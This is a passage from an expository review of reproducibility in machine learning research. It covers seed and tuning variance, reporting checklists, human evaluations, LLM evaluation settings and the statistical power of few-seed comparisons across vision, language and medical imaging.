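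Dufour and colleagues advise readers to treat FID gaps below about 2% as inconclusive, but elsewhere they put the limit at 3% to 4%. The higher figure is better for comparing two single runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so a gap of up to 3.6% is within two standard deviations and could easily be chance. These figures come from one family of models on one data set, and other generators could vary more or less.

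Many authors lack the computing resources to repeat training with new seeds. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on generating images from text, reports that no runs were repeated because each took one or two days on four high-end GPUs. Its error bars come from repeatedly resampling the images already generated. This is better than nothing, but if the results of Dufour and colleagues apply here, it captures only the smaller source of variation.

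Direct attempts to rebuild generative models have had mixed results. In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025), researchers rebuilt the model iCT from its paper because the official code was not public. Their best FID was 2.59, 5% worse than the original 2.46. That gap would pass a 10% tolerance but is larger than seeds alone would be expected to cause if iCT varies as little as Dufour's models. They also failed to match the published result for another model, EDM, on a set of small face images, even though they ran its official code. They suspect chance or different software versions.

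### Tricks at test time

Some vision results depend on steps that come after training, such as averaging predictions over altered copies of each image (test-time augmentation) or combining several models (ensembling). Both are legitimate if the paper mentions them.

Some benchmarks keep the correct answers secret and score submissions on a server. In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, researchers sometimes use undisclosed tricks to get a top score on such a benchmark, while the published paper demonstrates the plain method on another data set with public answers. A reader who checks the second result will reproduce it and may conclude that the first is sound too. The team has also seen researchers leave difficult examples out of a test. It gives no figures for how common these practices are.

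The metric-learning experiments give an idea of how much one omitted detail can affect a reproduction. The scores in the table above come from combining the outputs of four models. Single models trained with the contrastive loss averaged 59.7% on birds instead of 68.1%, and 69.8% on cars instead of 81.8%. Some of the gain may come from the longer list of numbers that four models produce together. A reader who didn't know about the combination would be 8 to 12 points short, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the 14 methods on either benchmark. Musgrave and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting both versions.

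### When the images are private

Medical imaging uses much the same networks as the rest of vision, but hospitals often can't publish their patients' scans. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) notes that medical papers very commonly describe their data as available upon request. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a review of research that computes numerical measurements from scans, cites an audit of 257 studies in leading radiology journals. Only 16 of the studies (6%) shared their data or used public data. In a broader set of radiology and nuclear medicine papers, the authors had made 1 of 161 private data sets available.

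Even a perfect description of a vision method isn't enough to reproduce its results without the original images. In medical imaging, for example, a reader can build the same network and train it on scans from another hospital, but if the score is different, they can't tell whether the method or the patients are the reason.

The situation is much better at a specialist machine learning conference. Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, checked all 316 full papers at the MIDL conference from 2018 to 2022. In 2022, 74% used a public data set and about 59% came with training code. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, found training code for only 25 (22%) of 113 deep learning studies published in five radiology journals in 2022, and a usable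 trained model for 13 (12%). How much researchers share seems to depend on a paper's audience as well as on the privacy of the data.

Even at MIDL, only 22% of papers over the five years provided the public data, training code and list of software versions that Simkó and colleagues considered necessary to train a similar model. They didn't run the code, so the share that would work may be lower.

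Medical papers often state their training settings. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* reviewed 69 studies and found that 70% gave the learning rate and 75% the optimizer, but only 12% released code. The text may therefore be more complete than the data or code, and a reader who wants to work from the text may have no data to train on.

Small test sets are another problem. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that their method beat earlier ones. In papers on image classification, the typical gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the typical test set had 500 images, so the new method classified about five more images correctly. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the same gain would mean 500 more correct classifications.

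Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's winning method was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. Many of those papers' claims could still be true, but the probability was above 30% for 58% of the classification papers, so a good many are probably false. The team had to assume how often competing models make the same mistakes, since papers rarely report this, but other plausible assumptions gave similar results.

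Readers usually can't judge this uncertainty from the papers. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) found that more than half of the 221 segmentation papers from the same conference did not assess variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

Researchers are also starting to audit the reproducibility of vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compares a benchmark's intended protocol with its released files. It runs no models, so it can reveal missing or inconsistent files but not whether anyone could obtain the same scores.

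### Have large pretrained models made vision harder to rebuild?

Many vision papers now adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from random weights. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined the acknowledgements in papers' code repositories and found that the top fifth of acknowledged repositories received 81.5% of them. They conclude that much recent progress comes from foundation models, large models that others build on, whose makers release the weights but not always the training code or data.

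Starting from pretrained weights can reduce the computing time a rebuild needs. Picard's ImageNet runs took about two to four hours each on one GPU because they started from pretrained weights. The longest ResNet-50 recipe, which started from scratch, took 4.6 days on four GPUs of the same type. If readers are allowed to download the pretrained model, as they download ImageNet, they only have to write and train the new part.

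The paper then has to identify exactly which weights it used. A vague description could throw a reproduction off by as much as the ten-point difference between starting networks on the bird images. Without the pretrained model's training data, readers also can't check whether it was trained on the test images. If the model's makers withdraw the weights, no description in a later paper can replace them.

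Pretrained models have probably made the new part of a typical vision paper easier to rebuild, but the complete experiment, including pretraining, too demanding for most readers. Someone reproducing a paper that introduces a foundation model can't start from a pretrained model, because that model is what they need to rebuild. If the training data is private, they face much the same problem as someone trying to reproduce a radiology paper without the scans, and they need far more computing power.

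## Can language research be reproduced from its papers?

How well a reader can rebuild a language paper depends largely on how the researchers got their scores. If they trained a model and scored it automatically, readers can often rebuild the experiment, at least approximately, as long as the data is public. Readers can rarely repeat a human evaluation from the paper. A test that only prompts a large language model (LLM) can be easy to repeat, but only if the paper reports many settings and the model is still available.

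### How often do scores match the second time?

Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared 549 published scores from 34 pairs of papers with the results of later attempts to reproduce them. In 36 cases the later team got no score, for instance because the code didn't work. Of the other 513 scores, 77 were identical to the original, 178 were better and 258 were worse. The 14% given earlier for identical scores comes from this review and is a share of all 549 scores. Excluding the 36 cases with no score, the share is 15%.

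About two fifths of the other scores were within 1% of the original, and only about a quarter differed by more than 5%, so most would pass Raff's 10% tolerance.

When the new score differed, it was worse 59% of the time. A split this uneven would be very rare in 436 independent comparisons if better and worse were equally likely. However, scores from the same paper tend to rise and fall together, which weakens the evidence. Belz and colleagues could not explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that some authors publish the best of several runs. Another is that the authors had tuned their settings, so a reader who guesses a missing one is more likely to lower the score than raise it.

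These figures do not measure reproduction from the paper alone, because the review counts reruns and rebuilds together. Having the code seems to help a lot in matching scores exactly. In one of the studies, a master's student spent up to eight hours on each of ten papers with public code and data, and matched 60 of 120 scores exactly. Belz and colleagues include these scores in their table, so the other studies together apparently matched 17 of 419 scores exactly (4%).

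The closest thing to a test of rebuilding language systems from their papers is a 2020 study of six systems from a competition on understanding arguments. The researchers followed the published descriptions, reused code where they had some, and set no time limit. One score matched exactly, the other five were within 0.036 of the original, and the six systems ranked in the same order. But the competition's data contained unintended clues to the answers, and when the researchers used a corrected version, the scores fell sharply. A reader could have rebuilt all six systems faithfully without noticing this flaw in the data. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, has a 2026 challenge aimed at this kind of problem. Its organizers ask participants to compare published results with trivial baselines and to test them on other data sets and languages.

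Language results can also depend on implementation details, such as whether a program converts every word to lower case or replaces rare words with a placeholder before training. Several studies in the review found that such choices had surprisingly large effects. Teams often discovered this while rebuilding a system from an incomplete description, when they had to try several values for a missing setting. Scoring details matter too. BLEU compares short sequences of words, so the score can change if one program treats "don't" as one word and another splits it in two. Missing information about data can be an even bigger problem. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a text-mining study in which it caused 80% of the failed reproductions.

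Researchers who get similar numbers may still disagree about what the numbers mean. Four teams tried to reproduce the same paper on scoring essays automatically, and all four reported similarly large deviations from the original, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

### Eight papers with public code

Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, tested whether public code is enough to reproduce a paper's results. They picked eight papers at random from the 723 at EMNLP 2021 that linked to code, and gave each the same limited time and computing budget. They got results for two of the eight, or 25%, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 59%.

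Even this is generous, because Arvan and colleagues counted any result as a success, whether or not it matched the paper's. One of the two papers introduced ReasonBERT, a language model with two versions. The table compares the paper's scores with those from the rerun on a question-answering test with only 16 training examples.

| Model | Reported score | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonBERT, version R | 41.3 | 34.8 |
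| ReasonBERT, version B | 33.2 | 5.8 |
| SpanBERT | 15.7 | 10.1 |
| SSPT | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| BERT | 9.9 | 5.8 |

None of the five scores is within 10% of the original, and version B lost its entire advantage over BERT. Arvan and colleagues suggest that the tiny training set and the random seed explain the differences. But the original scores were averages of five runs, so a drop from 33.2 to 5.8 seems too large for that explanation. For the other successful paper, they could make only one pass over the training data instead of 200, which makes it a different experiment. Their accuracy of 87.7% was still close to the reported 90.5%.

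The six failures came mostly from the code and the files it depended on, not from how the papers were written. Two repositories did not show which code produced which result. A third needed a file of pretrained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) that was no longer online. A fourth relied on an abandoned package for computing ROUGE, a metric for summaries, and the last two crashed. Two of the six groups of authors replied to requests for help, and one sent a fix, but it arrived too late for Arvan and colleagues to test.

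Someone who wrote new code from the text would avoid most of these problems, though not the missing embeddings. The result is therefore better evidence about the state of released code than about whether the text is enough. Arvan and colleagues considered a complete reimplementation outside the scope of their study.

### The best model can depend on the tuning budget

Researchers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters, keep the version that does best on validation data (examples set aside for this purpose), and publish its test score. More attempts tend to give a better score. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argue that a claim that one model beats another is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. They propose reporting the score that a researcher should expect from the best of n random attempts:

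E[best of n] = Σ v × ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ )

The sum runs over every validation score v that the authors observed. P(V ≤ v) is the share of their attempts that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. Raising the first share to the power n gives the chance that n attempts all score v or less. Subtracting the second share, raised to the same power, leaves the chance that the best of them scores exactly v.

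Suppose a simple model scores 38, 39, 39 and 40 in four attempts, and a complex one scores 30, 36, 40 and 42. For the complex model, the best of two attempts is 42 with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, 40 with probability 5/16, 36 with probability 3/16 and 30 with probability 1/16. The expected best score is therefore 39.5.

| Attempts | Simple model | Complex model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
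| 2 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 41.1 |

A researcher with time for one attempt should choose the simple model, and one with time for four should choose the complex one. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in a real comparison of two models that sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better than a convolutional network with fewer than about 10 attempts, but worse with more.

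The formula also shows how much work a published score may have required. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues needed about 55 attempts, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before they could expect to match the original validation score. The original paper did not explain how its authors chose the settings. Readers who know the best settings can skip this search, but those who have to find them could fail to match the score because they stopped too early.

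Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased and tends to give scores that are too low. In the example, there are six ways to pick two different attempts by the complex model, and the better score in each pair averages 40.3. The formula gives 39.5 because it also counts pairs that repeat an attempt. The bias matters most when n is close to the total number of attempts, and it doesn't affect the main argument about budgets.

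Dodge and colleagues read 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched. A reader could therefore often copy the winning model but could not tell whether the authors had tuned its competitors as carefully.

### What authors tick on a checklist

Language conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020, partly based on the list in *Show Your Work*. *Reproducibility in NLP* analyses 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "yes" 63% of the time. They reported 8 of 10 items more often than the EMNLP 2018 papers had, but the comparison is biased towards the newer papers, because their authors filled in the checklists, whereas Dodge and colleagues checked the 2018 papers themselves. Reporting barely changed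 across the four conferences, so the improvement may have stalled.

About 46% of submissions claimed to link to code. Reviewers rated these 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale than submissions without code, the largest gap for any item. But reviewers were only rating how reproducible they expected the work to be. The 46% figure may also be too high. When NeurIPS reviewers checked similar claims in 2019, the share with code fell from 39% to 28%, and the same rate of error would reduce 46% to about 33%.

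The answers are more worrying for readers who have only the paper. Among submissions without code, 20% did not explain their metrics, so readers might not know how to compute the score. About 44% of all submissions collected new data, and 14% of those did not describe how they collected it.

EMNLP 2025 published its checklists alongside the papers. Authors had to name the relevant section when they answered "yes" and give an explanation when they answered "no". Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 papers. They found contradictory answers in 6% of the checklists and classed 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" as inadequate. The second measure is too strict, because it counts every explanation of ten words or fewer as inadequate, and a short answer can be good. Explanations were also better for questions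 about experiments than for other topics. A more serious problem is that the section named for a "yes" sometimes does not answer the question, so readers who look there may not find what they need.

### When people do the scoring

Researchers usually can't even attempt to reproduce a human evaluation from the paper alone, because it leaves out necessary information. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Mille reviewed five years of human evaluations and estimated that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of them from publicly available information, and about 20% with the original authors' help. Public information includes more than the paper, so the share repeatable from the paper alone can't be higher than that 5%.

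Flaws in the original experiments were an obstacle, as well as missing information. The ReproHum project, which CiTIUS's *ReproHum* page calls the first study of its kind in language research, set out to have several laboratories repeat published human evaluations. Only 13% of the papers its organizers considered had low enough barriers and enough information that the team could obtain. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable, so the organizers decided instead to standardize each experiment first and then reproduce it twice. This can show how much human judgments vary under controlled conditions, but it no longer tests whether the original description was good enough.

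To repeat a human evaluation, a reader needs to know how the authors found and trained the raters, which texts they showed them, and what question they asked. If the paper omits the question, a reader who has to make one up may measure something else. Asking whether a text is "fluent" could produce a different ranking from asking whether it "sounds natural".

Even if a paper describes its human evaluation perfectly, anyone repeating it will have different raters, which can change the result. Suppose three raters compare two systems on a five-point scale, and raters' personal preferences for one system over the other have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average preference of a panel of three then has a standard deviation of 0.3/√3, or 0.17 points, and the difference between two such panels has a standard deviation of 0.24 points. If the original gap between the systems was 0.2 points,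 a new panel could easily reverse it. Having each panel rate more texts wouldn't help, because this uncertainty comes from the choice of raters.

Good documentation and helpful authors make a study easier to reproduce. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a team in Prague worked with the researchers who had built a system for finding errors in machine translations to repeat its human evaluation. The results generally supported the original conclusions, although some of the raters' judgments differed significantly from those in the first study.

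### What an LLM test has to report

An LLM prompting experiment can be hard to repeat from its paper, even though the reader trains nothing and writes little code, because the score depends on several choices that a short description can leave out.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting changes how random the choice is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and at a temperature of 0 the program always picks the more likely one. Another setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping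 when their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A third setting limits the length of the answer, and can cut the model off before it has finished reasoning.

Besides the question, a prompt usually includes instructions and perhaps worked examples, and a template adds markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Another program then has to find the final answer in the model's response and decide whether it is correct, for example whether "0.5" matches "1/2". A paper therefore has to give the exact model version, the complete prompt, the settings for choosing tokens, the rule for extracting answers, the scoring code and the number of runs.

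Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much these choices matter on mathematics tests. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They gave each of nine small models, whose weights anyone can download, the same test 20 times with different seeds, and some models' scores varied by up to 15 points. Each model's trained weights were the same in every run, whereas in reinforcement learning the seed affects training.

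In Hochlehnert and colleagues' main results, most of the standard deviations on AIME'24 are between 3 and 7 points. They also describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but those figures are probably ranges instead. The standard deviation for an image classifier on ImageNet is only 0.1 points, mainly because ImageNet is so much larger.

### Which claimed gains survived?

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions. Several groups had further trained a small model, R1-Distill, with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs and the standard deviation across those runs.

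| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found almost none of the 10% to 15% gains reported for the Open-RS models on several tests. They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved reliably.

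They may be too strict about some of the others. STILL-3 scored 6 points higher than R1-Distill on AIME'24. Two single runs could easily differ by that much, but these scores are averages of ten runs, and the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is not a very good explanation. But the gain on AIME'25 was only 1.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw similar drops in other models and took them as a sign that developers had fitted their models too closely to the older test.

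Reinforcement learning did bring clear gains when researchers applied it to models with little earlier training in reasoning. One method raised a model's accuracy on MATH500, a larger test, from 64% to 79%. Training on worked solutions by stronger models also gave consistent improvements.

These tests all used released weights. Nobody retrained the models from their papers, and doing so would have added the difficulties of reinforcement learning to those of evaluation.

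### Who counts the failed runs?

Tests of AI agents leave even more room for choice. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing LLMs and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Most dropped failures without showing how many there were, while others counted them as ordinary wrong answers. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, gets 30 wrong and crashes on 10, its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 67% if the program drops them. Both methods are defensible, but a reader who has only the score can't tell which one produced it.

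Masters and colleagues also collected cases in which different rules or programs gave different results for the same model. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with one group's evaluation code and 48.8% with another's. The programs used different prompts and extracted the answers differently.

The table shows the largest difference each study reports for a given choice. The first four rows are from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and the last three are from Masters and colleagues.

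| What changed | Test | Largest difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | AIME'24 | 15 |
| Temperature | Three mathematics tests | 15 |
| Top-p | Three mathematics tests | 8 |
| Computer cluster | AIME'24 | 8 |
| Prompt template | MMLU | 24.6 |
| Evaluation program | MMLU | 14.9 |
| Definition of success | MLE-Bench | 20.9 |

Typical differences are smaller than the ones in this table, some of which are partly noise. Even on identical computers, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages on AIME'24 would usually be about 4 points apart, so hardware may explain only half of the 8-point difference. The drop in the last row, from 34.2% to 13.3% on a set of machine learning competitions called MLE-Bench, is also less alarming than it looks, because it comes from applying a different standard for success to the same results. A paper can state which standard it uses in one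 sentence.

Masters and colleagues recommend publishing every step the agent took, including failures, along with the scoring rule. Other researchers could then recalculate the score or study something the authors had not considered, but they would still be checking the original runs.

### How much do authors report now?

The most detailed count comes from software engineering. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used LLMs for work such as writing code or fixing bugs. Only 85 papers (13.3%) had none of the seven types of problem they looked for. The most common problems were restricted access or unclear licences (35.9%), missing or unusable code (35.5%), and missing version information for models, data or software (32.2%).

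The results are better for a reader who wants to work from the text. Only 59 papers (9.2%) lacked prompts, token settings, training settings or model weights. The share that left these out of the text is probably higher, because Siddiq and colleagues also searched the repository when a paper left something out. A paper could also give all its prompts and settings but name the model only as "GPT-4", which leaves the reader to guess the version. Among the 2025 papers, 41% were missing some version information.

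In 2025, 34 of the 169 papers had a conference badge for their code and data. Siddiq and colleagues found code problems in 21% of these, compared with 34% of the papers without a badge. Half of the papers with badges lacked version information, compared with 39% of the rest. With so few papers, neither difference is conclusive, but there is no sign that badges have solved the version problem.

Language researchers seldom mention reproducibility problems in their own papers. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations they acknowledge, found only 181 papers (1.13%) that named a gap in reproducibility. In one, the researchers warned that their GPT-4 results might be hard to reproduce if the service changed.

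### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Many LLMs run only on their makers' computers. Researchers can send prompts over the internet but can't save a copy of the model. If the company updates the model without changing its name, the same prompt may get a different answer. A reader who gets a different score then can't tell whether the original result was a fluke, the published prompt was incomplete or the model had changed. Companies can reduce this problem by offering dated versions that they don't update, but researchers have to state in the paper which version they used.

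Companies eventually withdraw old models. In 2023, for example, OpenAI ended general access to Codex, a model for writing code that many researchers had tested. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it exactly, however complete the paper is. If the authors saved the model's answers, others can still check the scoring. They can also try the same prompts on another model to test whether the conclusion holds more widely, but a different result would not show that the original was wrong.

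### Do open models and shared tools solve the problem?

Downloadable weights keep a model available after its provider withdraws it, as long as the paper identifies the exact version and someone keeps a copy. Scores can still be unstable, as they were for the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, all of which had downloadable weights.

Shared evaluation tools are also only a partial solution, because there are several of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models on AIME'24 using two popular tools with the same settings. One model scored 26.6% with both tools, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. The researchers describe differences between tools as generally 1 to 2 points, which fits neither result. Each score came from only three runs, so the 4.5-point gap could be chance.

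They recommend going further, and have released a software container that anyone can run on a standard type of rented computer. They also advise running small tests at least ten times. Averaging ten runs would cut a standard deviation of 4.8 points to 1.5. Their advice to choose the best temperature for each model is more awkward, because it adds another search, and authors need to report its size.

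If an LLM test uses an open model, a named version of a shared tool and enough runs, a page of text could be enough to reproduce its score to within a point or two. Most experiments that involve training need a longer description. But this only works when the research question leaves the choice of model open. If the question is whether GPT-4 gives biased answers, testing an open model can't answer it.

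## What explains the differences between subfields?

The subfield itself may matter less than five causes that vary with it: which choices a paper leaves out, how sensitive the result is to them, whether shared defaults help the reader guess them, how noisy the scores are compared with the claimed gain, and how much computing power the experiment needs. A subfield can make a paper harder to reproduce only through specific problems like these, which also vary within each subfield. A language test with 30 questions is much noisier than one with 3,000, and some simulated robots are far more sensitive than others to the same setting.

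### Five causes

Every paper leaves out some choices, and readers often don't notice. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2026) collects 163 real gaps in descriptions of methods, mostly from questions that programmers had asked on GitHub. An omission counted as a gap only if two competent programmers could build materially different methods from the same description, so a missing learning rate usually didn't qualify. Ma and colleagues then gave language models descriptions with one gap each. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, located 40.5% of the real gaps, or 16.0% when it also had to classify them. Most of the real gaps come from vision and language papers, but Ma and colleagues attribute this to those areas having more public code and discussion, so the collection can't show which subfield leaves out the most.

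A detail missing from a paper matters only if the result depends on it. Omissions are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning because agents collect their own training data, so a small mistake can grow.

Shared defaults, such as the standard version of ResNet-50, help readers correctly guess details a paper omits, but they can also mislead. Gundersen and colleagues cite a case in which the documentation for Keras, a popular software library, misdescribed how the library set initial weights, and researchers who followed the documentation in PyTorch could not reproduce the results.

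How much noise matters depends on the size of the gain a paper claims. A variation of half a point is harmless if the gain is ten points, but could reverse the result if the gain is 0.3 points.

Computing power limits how many guesses a reader can test. The longest ResNet-50 recipe takes 4.6 days on four GPUs, so trying ten alternatives one after another would take about a month and a half. Readers often can't work out the computing time in advance from the paper. When Salunkhe and colleagues estimated it for 100 experiments, they could take only 20 of the figures directly from the papers. But extra computing power doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know what to try. In the same study, AI agents used an average of only 29% of their allowance in failed attempts.

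### A small model of guessing

Suppose a paper omits k choices and a reader guesses each one correctly with probability g, independently of the others. The chance of guessing them all correctly is gᵏ. If g is 0.9, that chance is 73% for three omitted choices and 35% for ten. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured g.

Now suppose that only a fraction m of wrong guesses affect the result. The chance of avoiding a harmful mistake is then

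(1 − m(1 − g))ᵏ

| Omitted choices | 90% of guesses right, every mistake matters | 90% right, 3 in 10 mistakes matter | 99% right, every mistake matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 91% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 40% | 74% |

A paper that omits 30 details can be about as easy to reproduce as one that omits three, if its subfield has stronger shared defaults for what papers leave out. Counting missing details is therefore a poor way to compare subfields unless we also know how well readers can guess those details and how much they matter.

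In practice, a reader's guesses are correlated. A reader who starts from the same library as the authors gets many choices right at once, while one who picks a different library may get many wrong. If the choice of library settled all ten omitted details, a reader with a 90% chance of picking the right library would have a 90% chance of a full match, compared with 35% for ten independent guesses that are each 90% likely to be right. This is why it helps so much when a paper that modifies PPO names its codebase.

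### What five seeds can detect

Even a perfect rebuild usually gives a slightly different score. If researchers train each of two methods with n seeds, and the scores of both have standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

s × √(2/n)

If scores have a standard deviation of s across seeds, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of 0.63s with five seeds per method. In a t-test, the observed difference has to be about 1.5s to be statistically significant, and the true difference has to be about 2s for the test to detect it 80% of the time. If the true difference is 1s, the test will miss it about seven times in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 17 seeds per method, and detecting a difference of 0.5s as often would take 64.

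| Experiment | Standard deviation | Difference that five seeds usually detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.10 points | 0.2 points |
| Small network on CIFAR-10 | 0.23 points | 0.5 points |
| R1-Distill on AIME'24 | 4.8 points | 10 points |
| TRPO on Hopper | about 130 | about 260 (9% of the average score) |
| PPO on HalfCheetah | about 1,300 | about 2,600 (85% of the average score) |

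The last two standard deviations are rough estimates from the intervals that Henderson and colleagues published for five runs. They differ by a factor of ten although both experiments train a simulated robot, so noise can vary widely even within reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Five seeds can be less reliable than calculated when some agents learn to walk and others get stuck.

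Readers often can't do this calculation for a particular paper because they don't know s. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) notes that researchers rarely measure s for language-model benchmarks, even though they use those benchmarks to choose between training methods.

### Where the noise comes from

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of noise on five tasks. The two image tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and labelling each pixel of photographs in the PascalVOC benchmark. The two text tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one passage implies another. The fifth task was predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

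The team varied one source at a time, such as the initial weights or the order of the training examples, and trained 200 models for each. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated the entire hyperparameter search 20 times with each search method, trying up to 200 settings per search. To measure the effect of the data, they repeatedly drew a random training set from the available examples and tested the model on examples left over.

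The choice of data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. Tuning caused about as much as the initial weights on average. On the image segmentation task, the team could not get identical results even with every seed fixed.

For the classification tasks, the limited size of the test set explains most of the effect of the data. If a model has accuracy a and the test set has n examples, chance in which examples it contains gives the score a standard deviation of about

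√(a(1 − a)/n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error of a benchmark score is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 test examples and 1.9 points with 250. Some of the apparent differences between subfields may therefore come from the size of their benchmarks.

Someone rebuilding a vision or language paper usually avoids this source of noise, because the benchmark fixes the training and test examples. The noise affects whether the better method would also win on new data, but not whether the published number can be reproduced. In reinforcement learning, each run collects new data, which could be one reason scores vary so much. Bouthillier and colleagues didn't include a reinforcement learning task, so their results can't confirm this.

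Tuning causes a less obvious problem. Researchers usually tune a method once and then run it with several seeds, so all the runs share whatever was lucky or unlucky about the tuning. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average over k runs is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

With ρ = 0.5, averaging 100 runs gives a variance of 0.505V, about the same as the 0.5V from averaging two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they tested the usual method, which changes only the initial weights between runs. Even on the task where this method did best, a large number of runs was about as precise as two complete repeats with new tuning. If a paper leaves out its settings and the reader has to tune the method again, the new score could fall well outside the published error bars even if nobody made a mistake.

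Published gains on these benchmarks averaged about twice the standard deviation across complete repeats. Five complete repeats of each method would therefore usually detect an average gain but miss many smaller ones. Repeating the tuning takes more computing time than most researchers have, though. For one comparison, 100 complete repeats took 1,070 hours, while 100 runs with a single round of tuning took 21 hours.

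Bouthillier and colleagues suggest calling an improvement meaningful if one method would beat the other in at least 75% of comparisons between single runs. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a difference of about one standard deviation. They calculate that reliably detecting a difference of this size takes 29 runs of each method. The reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues examined commonly used five or fewer.

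### Forty-one ways to go wrong

In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen and colleagues list 41 decisions that can lead to a false conclusion or a failed reproduction. Only seven of them are mainly about documentation.

| Group | Decisions | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study design | 8 | Weak baselines, tuning only the new method |
| Algorithm | 6 | Initial weights, order of examples |
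| Implementation | 7 | Software version, type of processor |
| Observation | 7 | Data splits, image alterations, simulator behavior |
| Evaluation | 6 | Selective reporting, unsuitable statistical tests |
| Documentation | 7 | Unclear writing, missing steps, dead links |

The list's examples give some idea of where each decision matters most, although the list doesn't rank the decisions or sort them by subfield. In reinforcement learning, the main concerns are the simulator's behavior, the initial set-up and the seeds. In vision, preprocessing and random alterations to the training images matter more, and Gundersen and colleagues cite a study that found authors had altered their data without mentioning it. Weak baselines are also a serious problem in vision, as metric learning showed.

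Results in language research depend more on how the data is split and who labels it. In one study of programs that analyze sentence structure, scores differed by 2% to 12% between the standard split and random ones. A reader who has the standard split can match the published score, but the ranking of the programs may hold only for that split.

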